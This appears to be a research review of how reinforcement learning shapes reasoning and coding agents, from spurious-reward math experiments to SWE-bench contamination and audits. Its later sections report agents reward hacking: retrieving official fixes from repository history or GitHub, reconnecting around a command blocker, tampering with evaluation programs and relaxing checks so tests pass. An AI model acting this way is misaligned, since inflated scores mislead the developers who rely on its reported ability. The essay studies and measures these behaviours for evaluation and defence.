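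Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6%. If both accuracy figures had stayed the same, this change of habit would have raised the overall score to

$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5,$$

a gain of 10 points, or nearly half of the 21.4. This treats problems on which the model switched to code as typical of the rest. Shao and colleagues also measured the switch directly, averaging over different rewards, and found that 58.3% of the gain came from problems that the model had first answered in prose and later answered with code.

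To test whether code caused the improvement, they made the untrained Qwen model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because Llama had no useful habit of solving problems with code. They also ran training in which answers with Python could never earn a reward. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, and rewarding correct answers still improved its scores. Code therefore explains an important part of the improvement, but not all of it.

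The closest parallel for a coding agent would be one that runs tests in 65% of its rollouts before training and 95% afterwards, and passes more often when it tests. Qwen showed the same pattern when its rewards were random, even though such a pattern would make the habit look learned from reward.

The effects of the informative and uninformative rewards differed visibly in one way. When correct answers were rewarded, the use of code also rose at first, but it later fell as the model became better at reasoning in prose. A habit that rises and then falls as the model's abilities change is better evidence that the model learned from the reward than one that becomes universal.

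#### How low was the starting score?

The size of the gain also depends on the prompt used before training. Liu and colleagues tested the same Qwen model on the same benchmark and got 50.6% with Qwen's official format, 69.0% with the bare question, and 0.0% with R1-Zero's format. Shao and colleagues used the official system prompt, so their starting score of 49.4% is close to the 50.6%. Random rewards added 21.4 points, which raised the score to 70.8%, only 1.8 points above the untrained model's score with the bare question. Correct rewards raised it to 78.5%, which is 9.5 points above that bare-question score.

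The two evaluations differ in details, but they suggest that random rewards mainly helped the model recover from an unsuitable prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the experiments, reports that the model's performance rose by 19.4% without any training when the prompt contained meaningless placeholder text. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, compare their trained models with starting scores that are too low. Kimi K2.5 scored differently in Cursor's harness and in its developer's own evaluation, which raises the same concern about coding agents.

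### How clipping could favour likely tokens

A low starting score left room for an easy gain, but it doesn't explain why random rewards moved the model towards that gain. Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause was clipping, a part of GRPO that the simplified formula at the start left out.

The trainer samples a batch of answers and then usually makes several updates with it. As the weights change, so does the probability of each token in those answers. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it:

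$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{everything before it})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token} \mid \text{everything before it})}.$$

GRPO then maximises, for each token,

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where $A$ is the answer's advantage and clip moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest limit. Shao and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If $A$ is positive and the ratio has already passed 1.2, the expression is constant and the update pushes the token no further up. If $A$ is negative and the ratio has fallen below 0.8, the update pushes it no further down. The purpose is to stop any one batch from changing the model too much.

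Random rewards make $A$ zero on average, so its positive values contribute some amount $\mu$ to the average and its negative values contribute $-\mu$. Without clipping these cancel everywhere. With clipping, the average push on the token's probability is proportional to

$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon < \rho < 1+\varepsilon,\\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon. \end{cases}$$

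When a token's probability is below the range, clipping removes the updates that would lower it further and keeps those that would raise it. Above the range, only the updates that would lower it remain. Clipping therefore tends to return every token to its old range, but it doesn't affect all tokens equally, because a probability can't exceed 1.

A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping never pushes it back down, but clipping does push it back up if its probability falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and random variation can easily carry it past either one. Likely tokens can therefore drift upwards freely while unlikely ones can't, and over many updates the model should come to do more of what it usually does. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B this meant writing Python, which happened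 to help. A model whose usual approach works badly would gain nothing or get worse.

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by turning clipping off directly in some runs. In others, they made only one update per batch, so that the ratio stayed at 1 and clipping never applied. Neither change reliably improved scores, and neither produced the same rise in the use of code over 650 steps. But the runs with clipping turned off directly varied greatly with the random seed, and some still reached high scores.

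### Disputes over the explanation

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times. The model often improved with clipping off, and sometimes got worse with it on. If the gains can occur without clipping, clipping can't be their only cause. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point.

Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that, with their settings, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Their new runs are a stronger reason to doubt that clipping is essential, because the theoretical argument compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards the ordinary part averages to zero, so over enough steps a much smaller correction can outweigh it if the correction always points the same way.

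The researchers think strong models benefit because fewer of the random rewards go to wrong answers. A Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before training became unstable and its score collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, made no clear progress when the training problems were harder.

The mathematics behind this explanation accounts for less than it seems to. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right. With correct rewards, the advantages of the right answers (before dividing by the standard deviation) would sum to $n(G-n)/G$. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of this sum random rewards destroy on average, and the result is also

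$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

The loss equals the useful signal, so on average nothing favours right answers. The variance is $n(G-n)/4G$, which is largest when half the answers are right. With 16 answers, it is 1 when eight are right and about 0.44 when 14 are. The lower variance helps explain why strong models have smoother training curves, but not why their scores should rise.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues use the same fact, that random rewards should produce no change on average, to test training algorithms. They report that performance stays flat with algorithms that follow the true gradient. A rise under random rewards would then be due to a bias in the algorithm or to chance in a particular run.

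Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation in the February 2026 revision of their paper and stated it more firmly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a later survey of errors in automatic rewards, treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. *Mirage or Method?* links the unusual results to how often the model could already solve the task in several attempts. This agrees with most of the evidence above, though it identifies where such gains occur more than what causes them.

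### When the model has seen the problems

Another possibility is that Qwen had already seen MATH-500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested this by giving models only the first part of each problem. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing words, about $2^{24}$ being a perfect $n$th power, and then gave the right answer, 7. The prompt doesn't mention $2^{24}$, so the model must have seen this problem before.

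Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On problems published in May 2025, after the models' release, neither model completed any exactly. Being better at guessing how a problem will continue therefore doesn't fully explain Qwen's lead on MATH-500.

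Wu and colleagues then built a set of arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. A program strings together random whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes into calculations of up to 20 steps. The answers often have long decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost always be zero. They used a graded reward instead:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

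where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the true one, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 100 and the model gives 100.5, it loses 0.25 for the absolute error and 0.0025 for the relative error, which leaves about 0.75.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for calculations of five and ten steps. The model improved steadily with the true reward, until its average reward was higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, which were smaller on the longer calculations. When they reversed the reward, so that worse answers earned more, performance collapsed.

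They conclude that random rewards help Qwen retrieve answers it has memorised. The experiment supports this, but the long random calculations it used as unseen problems are also a different kind of task from competition mathematics. A habit of writing Python without running it may be much less useful for such calculations. Results on new competition problems partly address this. On the 2025 AIME, a high-school contest held after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that the rewards other than correct answers changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On the 2024 contest, random rewards had added 10.2 points. The smaller effect in 2025 is consistent with memorisation, although results are noisy because a contest has only 30 problems.

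Chen and colleagues reject memorisation as the general explanation, but neither of the results they cite settles the question. Their distilled Llama model also improved, but they note that its base model and its teacher both show signs of having seen MATH-500. A smaller Qwen-Math model failed to improve even though it may have seen the problems, but the same model did improve in Shao and colleagues' runs, only more slowly.

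Memorisation and clipping are partly compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues themselves rely on clipping, which lets the probability of a memorised answer's tokens drift upwards because those tokens are already very likely. The direction in which a score can move depends on what the model has already learned, whether a memorised answer or a habit of writing code. What causes the score to move is a separate question, which Chen and colleagues' runs without clipping leave open.

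### The missing run for coding agents

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using uninformative rewards as a control. For a coding agent, this means training twice from the same starting model, with the same tasks, prompt, harness and optimiser, but making the reward independent of the patch in one of the runs. Nobody appears to have published such a run for an agent that uses tools. This control would be a natural addition to the reporting standard that Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, their review of rewards for software work.

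A good way to randomise the rewards would be to shuffle the real ones among the attempts at each task. If three of eight attempts pass, three attempts still earn 1, but they are chosen at random. Groups in which all attempts pass or all fail still contribute nothing, so the amount of training stays comparable. Attempts that run tests would be no more likely to earn a reward than the others, so the average push towards testing from the outcome reward would be zero.

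Suppose training with real rewards raises the share of rollouts that include testing from 60% to 90%. If the share stays near 60% with shuffled rewards, the increase required the information in the real rewards. If it rises to 85%, most of the increase came from something else in the set-up. Comparing pass rates in the same way would show how much of the score gain required a working reward.

The control would be especially informative for DeepSWE-Preview, which masks unfinished attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts run out of steps and keep their reward of 0, while the other six each receive 0 or 1 with equal probability. The group's mean reward is 0.375 on average and a submitted attempt's expected reward is 0.5, so its expected advantage is +0.125. The update then favours whatever submitted attempts have in common, even though the reward contains no information about the patch. A rise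 in testing under these conditions would be an artefact of the masking.

Training with shuffled rewards would not reveal every artefact. Long and short attempts are then equally likely to have a positive advantage, so the effect of GRPO's division by length cancels on average, and detecting it still requires a change of optimiser.

Each kind of run would also need to be repeated several times, since the results without clipping differed so much between seeds. The runs can't be too short either, because in Shao and colleagues' experiments most of the rewards raised Qwen's use of code to about 90% within 15 steps, but random rewards took much longer. At DeepSWE-Preview's scale, even one extra run would cost about as much as 48 of the mathematics runs, so it would be sensible to start with a smaller agent.

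The mathematics results don't clearly predict the outcome of such a run. Shao and colleagues saw little improvement from almost any reward in models that had already been through reinforcement learning, and Wu and colleagues saw only marginal gains in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most coding agents start from models like these, which suggests that random rewards would do little for them. But Chen and colleagues report early gains from random rewards in QwQ-32B, a post-trained reasoning model.

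## Qwen3-Coder-Next: longer work and answers found in repository history

Among coding agents, the closest thing to such a control run is in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen Team. The report compares two reinforcement learning runs, one where the agent could download the official fix for the bug it was working on and one where a filter blocked the download.

The team reports that two behaviours emerged in training, neither of them named in the reward. The agent learned to look up official fixes. With the filter in place, it also came to work much longer, and its average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130. (A turn is one response from the model, usually with a tool call.)

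### Training before the reward

Qwen3-Coder-Next is an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. It had trained on much agent work before reinforcement learning. Mid-training covered trillions of tokens, including about 600 billion tokens of code arranged by repository and rollouts by a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, in six harnesses. The team discarded rollouts that failed, never finished or contained malformed tool calls. Supervised fine-tuning then added more rollouts that the team had checked by execution.

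The starting model had therefore already imitated many successful attempts by a larger agent, and may have picked up working habits from them. More of this mid-training data improved results in the harness the data came from, but this carried over only weakly to other harnesses. This suggests the model was partly learning how to work in a particular harness.

Qwen3-Coder-Next could also have learned the shortcut during mid-training, before it received any reward. The filtering rules that the team lists would not remove a rollout in which the larger model looked up the answer, because it would still pass the tests, finish properly and contain valid tool calls.

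Reinforcement learning then produced a specialist in software engineering, one of several specialist models. The reward depended on completing the task. Training also penalised attempts that exceeded a maximum number of turns, and the tokens of malformed tool calls. Finally, the team distilled the specialists into a single model by training it to reproduce what they do. The released model is the distilled one, so outsiders can't use it to repeat the measurement of 50 and 130 turns.

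### How looking up the fix pays

Many of the training tasks come from bugs that developers of public projects have already fixed. An agent can copy the fix if it finds it in the project's later history. The Qwen Team took the usual precaution of removing that history from the agents' copies of the project, along with any link back to the original. But later in training, the agents reconnected their copies to the public project or downloaded its history again.

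The team kept network access because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. It wrote a rule, the blocker, that refuses any command combining a link to the project with a network access tool, and returns a message that the action is prohibited. After improving the rule, the team inspected rollouts by hand and found that the behaviour had effectively disappeared.

The group-based update described earlier can explain both the habit's growth and its disappearance, although the team doesn't name its optimiser in its account of this run. Suppose two of eight attempts look up the fix and pass, while two of the other six pass unaided. The mean reward is 0.5, so the advantages of the two lookups sum to +1 and training reinforces looking things up. With the blocker, those two attempts waste a turn or two and then must solve the bug like the rest. If they pass as often as the others,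 training neither reinforces nor discourages lookups. The blocker can therefore stop the habit from growing without any penalty.

The shortcut helps most on tasks that the agent can't otherwise solve. If all eight attempts at a task fail, the model learns nothing from them, but if one passes by looking up the fix, training reinforces looking up answers.

### The same score with and without the blocker

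The Qwen Team plots the score on SWE-bench Verified against training steps for both runs. With the blocker, a rise should come mostly from patches that the agent worked out itself, apart from any it remembered from pretraining. Without the blocker, the score combines two success rates:

$$\text{score} = (1-h)\,p_{\text{work}} + h\,p_{\text{lookup}},$$

where $h$ is the share of attempts that look up the fix. If the agent solves 50% of tasks by working and 95% by looking up, an increase in $h$ from 0 to 40% raises the score from 50% to 68%. The agent is no better at fixing bugs than before.

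The team gives no such breakdown for Qwen3-Coder-Next, but its paper *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) gives one for another of its models, Qwen-Turbo. The paper compares a version trained with a behaviour monitor to one trained without it. The monitor checks each full rollout for known shortcuts to the answer and penalises the tokens involved. The team regularly looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. The table below shows results on SWE-bench Verified as percentages of all attempts; each total is the sum of the two rows above it.

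| Outcome | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 36.49 | 64.98 |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 41.35 | 0.70 |
| All passes | 77.84 | 65.68 |

The model trained without the monitor scores 12 points higher on total passes, but more than half of its passes involved a detected shortcut. During that run, the total could keep rising while shortcuts made up a growing share of passes, and passes without shortcuts fell sharply late in training.

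This fall doesn't prove that the model became worse at fixing bugs, because an agent that looks up a fix might have been able to write one. The model trained without the monitor passed 75% of its attempts with no detected shortcut, compared with 66% for the model trained with the monitor. Those attempts were probably at easier tasks, so this comparison isn't fair either. The team could check whether ability fell by testing both models in an environment where neither can look up the answer.

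### From 50 turns to 130

The Qwen Team calls the growth in turns a "long-horizon" coding ability. That may be right, since hard bugs often require more reading, more testing and several attempts at a fix. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of useful extra work. An agent trained from Qwen3.8-27B had to make a file reader in the astronomy library Astropy case-insensitive. Early in training it took 10 steps, stopped once the existing tests passed, and failed a hidden test. Late in training it took 32 steps, corrected two related parts of the reader, tried unusual inputs and passed everything. The researchers deliberately chose a failed early attempt and a successful late one, so we can't tell from this pair how often extra steps help.

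The blocker could also make attempts longer than in the run without it, because an agent that can't download the fix must work it out itself. But the rise from 50 to 130 turns happened within the run with the blocker. The blocker explains that rise only if the agent had downloaded fixes early in the run, perhaps before the team improved the rule, or if it spent more and more turns on commands that the blocker refused. A turn count for the run without the blocker would help test this explanation, but the team doesn't give one.

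The reward also didn't penalise extra turns below the maximum number of turns, whereas Composer 2's length penalty applies to every turn. It would therefore favour a habit of rechecking that added 80 turns, even if the habit raised the pass rate by only one percentage point. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-MILE* that successful attempts may contain redundant exploration, which a reward based only on the outcome can't distinguish from productive steps.

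The average could also rise if hard tasks, which usually take longer, made up more of the attempts late in training, even if the agent worked no longer on any given task. The Qwen Team doesn't say whether its average is over training tasks, whose mix could change, or a fixed benchmark.

#### Gains without more turns

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) provides the best evidence against using the number of turns as a measure of ability. Xiaomi trained its model MiMo-V2.6-Flash on coding tasks with and without an extra grader. The grader compares all attempts at a task and, among those that pass, shifts credit towards patches that are precise, small and consistent with the surrounding code. Without the grader, the number of turns grew rapidly, more attempts hit the length limit, and gains in pass rate became hard to sustain. Turns stayed roughly stable when the grader was used, and the pass rate continued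 to improve through step 52.

In this experiment, working for more turns was neither necessary for the model to improve nor enough to keep it improving. Audits also found that models trained without the grader increasingly hid errors or relaxed checks to get tests to pass, so some of their extra work may have gone into these workarounds.

Other studies also found that longer work wasn't necessarily better. *SWE-Master* reports that after reinforcement learning its agent ran more tests, made more edits and most often used 120 to 140 turns, near its limit. Longer attempts succeeded less often before and after training, probably because hard tasks take longer. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then checked their programs with hidden tests that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but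 fewer of the hidden ones, and more rounds of work didn't reliably close that gap and sometimes widened it. The experiment involved no training, but it shows that an agent can keep working to pass tests without producing a program that meets the specification.

Step counts can overstate how much an agent's work has grown. On tasks that required building a whole feature, the average attempt by Zhang and colleagues' agent grew from 77 to 111 steps, an increase of over 40%. But the agent had divided its work into smaller steps, writing 35% less text per step and slightly less in total.

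#### Stopping the agent early

The Qwen Team could distinguish between these explanations by giving an early and a late checkpoint the same unseen tasks, with no answers available to find, and comparing their pass rates at limits of 50, 130 and 300 turns. If the late checkpoint does as well at 50 turns as at 130, the extra turns are mostly a habit that doesn't affect its pass rate. If its pass rate is much lower at 50, it needs the extra turns to solve some of the tasks.

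It would still be unclear whether the early model lacked the ability or just stopped too soon. One way to check would be to have the harness ask the early model to continue each time it tries to submit. If it then catches up with the late model, training mainly taught persistence. If it uses the extra turns and still fails, the late model has learned to use long attempts in a way the early one couldn't.

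Cui and colleagues' system allows a more detailed check by repeating every code change in a separate copy and running the hidden tests there while the agent continues to work in the original. This adds only about two seconds per attempt. The results would show at which turn the patch first passes. If most successful attempts first pass by turn 50 but continue to turn 130, the later turns aren't needed to fix the bug, although the agent may need some of them to confirm the fix.

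Finally, counting turns and refused commands in the runs with and without the blocker would show how much the lost shortcut contributes.

### How common the shortcuts are, and whether they help

*The Verification Horizon* also gives counts of Qwen-Turbo's suspicious behaviour on its training tasks, where the overall pass rate was 59.99%. The team had already removed later history from the projects and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. The last column gives the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables that ranges from −1 to 1.

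| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Pass rate (%) | Correlation with passing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.00 | 51.62 | −0.112 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11 | 56.55 | −0.036 |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.25 | 41.47 | −0.113 |
| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.03 | 61.69 | +0.010 |
| Retrieving a solution file or patch | 4.32 | 72.34 | +0.054 |

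Searching the repository history was about five times as common as retrieving a solution. Attempts that searched the history passed slightly less often than average. There was usually little to find because later history had been removed. Attempts that retrieved a solution had a pass rate 12 percentage points above average.

These correlations mix easy and hard tasks, so they may hide how useful a shortcut is. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at easy tasks and 100 at hard ones. On easy tasks, it searches in 5 attempts and passes 90% of the time whether or not it searches. On hard tasks, it searches in 40 attempts and passes 40% of those, but only 20% of the others. Overall, attempts with a search pass 46% of the time and those without pass 63%, so searching looks harmful even though it doubles the agent's success on hard tasks. Training would still reinforce searching, because the update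 compares attempts at the same task. To tell whether this happened with Qwen-Turbo, the team would need to compare attempts with and without a search within each task.

Zhang and colleagues found a much stronger link with reward. In one early run, their agent used leaked reference code in 12.33% of its attempts at feature-building tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The leaks included copies of finished code in build folders, package archives and caches as well as project history. These two shares are enough to compare the chances of earning a reward:

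$$\frac{P(\text{reward}\mid\text{leak used})}{P(\text{reward}\mid\text{no leak used})} = \frac{0.4284/0.1233}{0.5716/0.8767} \approx 5.3.$$

An attempt that used a leak was over five times as likely to earn a reward as one that did not. The tasks were also very hard. In an initial screening of eight attempts per task, about 82% of tasks had no successful attempts. The training update should favour shortcuts most strongly under these conditions. The researchers removed the leaks after finding them.

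The same behaviour has appeared in other training projects. *One to More, More to One* (2026) reports that an audit of unrestricted trial runs found agents searching later repository history and public code-hosting sites for the fix. Xiaomi saw that its agents tended to take shortcuts in early experiments, then cleaned its environments repeatedly and gave confirmed shortcuts zero reward. In its final runs, confirmed shortcuts stayed below 2% of attempts.

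### A habit that nobody intended

Looking up answers is better evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a habit nobody asked for than running tests is. An agent may start running tests because of an instruction in the prompt, a reward for good style, or demonstrations that developers chose because they included tests. Developers have no reason to encourage copying the official fix in any of these ways, and they work to prevent it, just as they work to stop agents from deleting validation code to make a build succeed.

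The Qwen-Turbo comparison strengthens the case because only one of the two models was trained with a monitor that penalized shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor took detected shortcuts in 37.76% of attempts on average, compared with 1.31% for the model trained with it. In the run without the monitor, the share of successes that relied on shortcuts also grew during training. Together, these results make it likely that the ordinary test reward reinforced the habit. The difference between the models alone could mean that the starting model already took many shortcuts and the penalty removed them. No published experiment on whether coding agents run tests has both changed the reward and measured a rise in the behaviour during training.

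It is harder to say how much of the habit was new. Searching a project's history and downloading a newer version are ordinary developer skills, and pretraining data contains many examples of both. In one of Xiaomi's cases, an agent working on the testing tool pytest installed a more recent release and read its code to see whether the problem had been fixed. An engineer with the same bug might sensibly do this too. For the habit to form, the agent only had to try this on a training task and be rewarded. Mid-training on a larger model's rollouts may have already taught the whole sequence of steps. Earlier stages can also influence the habit, since the model's behaviour improved when Xiaomi added mid-training examples in which the model notices and corrects the shortcut.

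The Qwen Team describes lookups as appearing in the later stages of reinforcement learning but gives no count for the starting model, so lookups may have been very rare or already fairly common before this training.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine recent models 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three attempts per task. The models had no network access or later repository history, so they couldn't find the answer, but eight of them still looked for it on some tasks. The ninth, Claude Opus 4.8, was flagged once in all its attempts, for querying installed packages during a build problem, which Gui regards as normal engineering.

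The eight models can't have learned the habit in Gui's environment, because searching brought no reward there. Gui believes they learned it during reinforcement learning in environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, especially given the Qwen-Turbo results, but Gui didn't compare any model before and after reinforcement learning. Models could also learn the habit by imitating other agents. All nine models had the same tools and instructions, so the contrast with Claude suggests that the habit depends on how a developer trains its model.

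These results make Cursor's and Together AI's claims more plausible, because if reinforcement learning can make an unwanted habit common, it can do the same for running tests. But training that reliably teaches an agent to copy answers could still have little effect on how often it tests its own work, because testing may raise the chance of a reward much less. A leaked answer made a reward more than five times as likely in Zhang and colleagues' run, while checking its own work gave Ye and colleagues' agent an advantage of about four percentage points.

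## SWE-bench Verified: when the measured gain is partly memory

Most of the agents described so far got their headline scores on SWE-bench Verified or a benchmark built the same way. The answers to these benchmarks are public, so a score can rise after reinforcement learning because the agent has become better at fixing bugs, remembers more of the answers, or has become better at finding them. Developers usually assume the first explanation.

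### Public bugs, merged fixes and hidden tests

The original SWE-bench (2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a resolved GitHub issue, a public report of a bug or missing feature. The agent receives the issue text and a copy of the code from just before the fix. The developers' merged fix, called the gold patch, is the reference answer. The agent's patch is checked with hidden tests, some of which fail before the developers' fix and pass after it, while others pass both before and after. The agent solves the task only if its patch passes all of them.

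Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers for each. It released the best 500 in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*).

Every part of a task is on the public internet. The issue and the gold patch are on GitHub, and every later release of the project contains the repaired code. The developers usually wrote the tests as part of the same change, so the tests are public too and are missing only from the agent's copy of the repository. The benchmark itself has been public since late 2023. A model may therefore have memorised a fix during training, or an agent may find it while working. Even when nothing leaks, the tests may reject a correct patch or accept an incorrect one, because the developers wrote them to check one particular fix.

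### Fixes the model remembers

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same. It cited faulty tests and memorised solutions.

To look for memorised solutions, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. One judge model graded how much new, task-specific information each answer contained, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce a gold patch or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Claude quoted a code comment from an Astropy fix word for word.

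OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so we can't tell how many points came from memory. A model might also reveal more under 15 turns of questioning than it uses when it fixes a bug. In one clear example, though, GPT-5.2 did use such knowledge while working on a Django task. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled that Django had added it in about version 4.1.

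Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, measured memory across whole sets of tasks. They gave models only the project's name and the issue text, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the Verified tasks. On issues from other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas, the best models got only a little over half right. o3 still scored 70% on the Verified tasks whose issues don't mention the file.

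Someone who knew Django well could often guess the file too, so this test can't separate memory of a task from familiarity with a project. In a test that separates them better, they deleted the functions that the gold patch had changed and asked the model to write them again. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% of the five-token sequences it wrote matched the real code on Verified tasks, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. Familiarity with the projects should have helped with both.

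They also showed models the code just before each change and asked them to continue it. The models exactly reproduced at least one changed passage in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, depending on the model. Some of these passages may be short enough to guess, and the researchers didn't run this test on unseen tasks for comparison.

#### Disguising the code

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how newer models' scores changed when the code looked unfamiliar. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Software between the agent and the project translated the invented names back to the originals before running any command.

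GPT-5.4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Renaming lowered scores the most, while rewording the issue had little effect.

Names also carry meaning, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with memory. One renaming changed Django's `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`, which poorly describes a set of database queries. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B picked the right file for 62% of bugs when it saw the real file paths and 42% when it saw aliases.

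Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. If the disguise had lowered its score by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15. The equal scores support the memory explanation, but chance could have hidden a drop of four or five tasks.

The disguise also changed how the agents worked. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 100 actions per task instead of 46, and over 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch. How much an agent searches in familiar projects may therefore poorly predict how much it searches elsewhere. A developer who compares search counts on SWE-bench Verified before and after training is partly measuring what the model remembers.

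### Why memory can distort a gain

As with DeepSWE-Preview, memorised fixes can produce a gain only if the model recalls more of them after training than before, but that gain can be large.

Suppose 40 of 100 tasks have leaked. The starting model recalls the fix for half of these and fails the other half. It solves 30% of the 60 clean tasks, so its score is 20 + 18 = 38. If reinforcement learning raises recall to 90% and changes nothing else, the score rises 16 points to 36 + 18 = 54, even though the model is no better at fixing bugs it hasn't seen.

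In general, if $L$ is the share of leaked tasks, $r$ the share of those that the model recalls, and $s$ its success rate on clean tasks, the change in score is

$$\Delta\text{score} = L\,\Delta r + (1-L)\,\Delta s.$$

The false gain is smaller if the model can solve some leaked tasks without remembering them. If it solves 30% of those too, the score rises from 44 to about 55.

Contamination can also hide real progress. Suppose 40% of the tasks have leaked, the model recalls the fixes for 90% of those from the start, and training raises its success rate on clean tasks from 30% to 50%. If it still fails the leaked tasks that it doesn't recall, its overall score rises by only 12 points, from 54% to 66%.

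Reinforcement learning could plausibly increase recall, because a remembered patch that passes the tests earns the same reward as one the agent worked out. Wu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from memorised mathematics problems. But nobody appears to have tested the same coding model's memory before and after reinforcement learning. For memory to explain all 19 points of DeepSWE-Preview's rise, the model would have to solve nearly a fifth of the benchmark using remembered fixes it had failed to use before. That seems a lot, although memory could easily account for a few points.

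### Fixes the agent looks up

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, documents a false gain from lookups during a reinforcement learning run at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. SWE-Bench Pro is a newer benchmark with longer tasks, also taken from the history of real projects. The team became suspicious because the model hadn't improved in the same way on other benchmarks. They found that the agent's copies of the projects still contained later history, and that the agent had searched this history for the fix.

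Removing that history wasn't enough, because agents then looked for the fix on GitHub or in other releases, as the Qwen Team's and Xiaomi's agents had. Blocking GitHub entirely was difficult because the benchmark's software needed it to install dependencies.

#### How much of the score depends on lookups

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by Jain at Cursor, reports an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain did not tell the auditing agent which attempts had passed. Opus found the fix on the web in 57% of attempts and in the project's history in 9%. Among successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix. When Jain removed the history and restricted network access to package registries, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

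If 63% of the successes relied on retrieval, those successes contributed about 55 points, but sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14. Opus could apparently still solve about three quarters of those tasks, either by working out the fix or by remembering it.

Jain made the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual. Scores are percentages, and the models ran at the reasoning settings in brackets.

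| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 |
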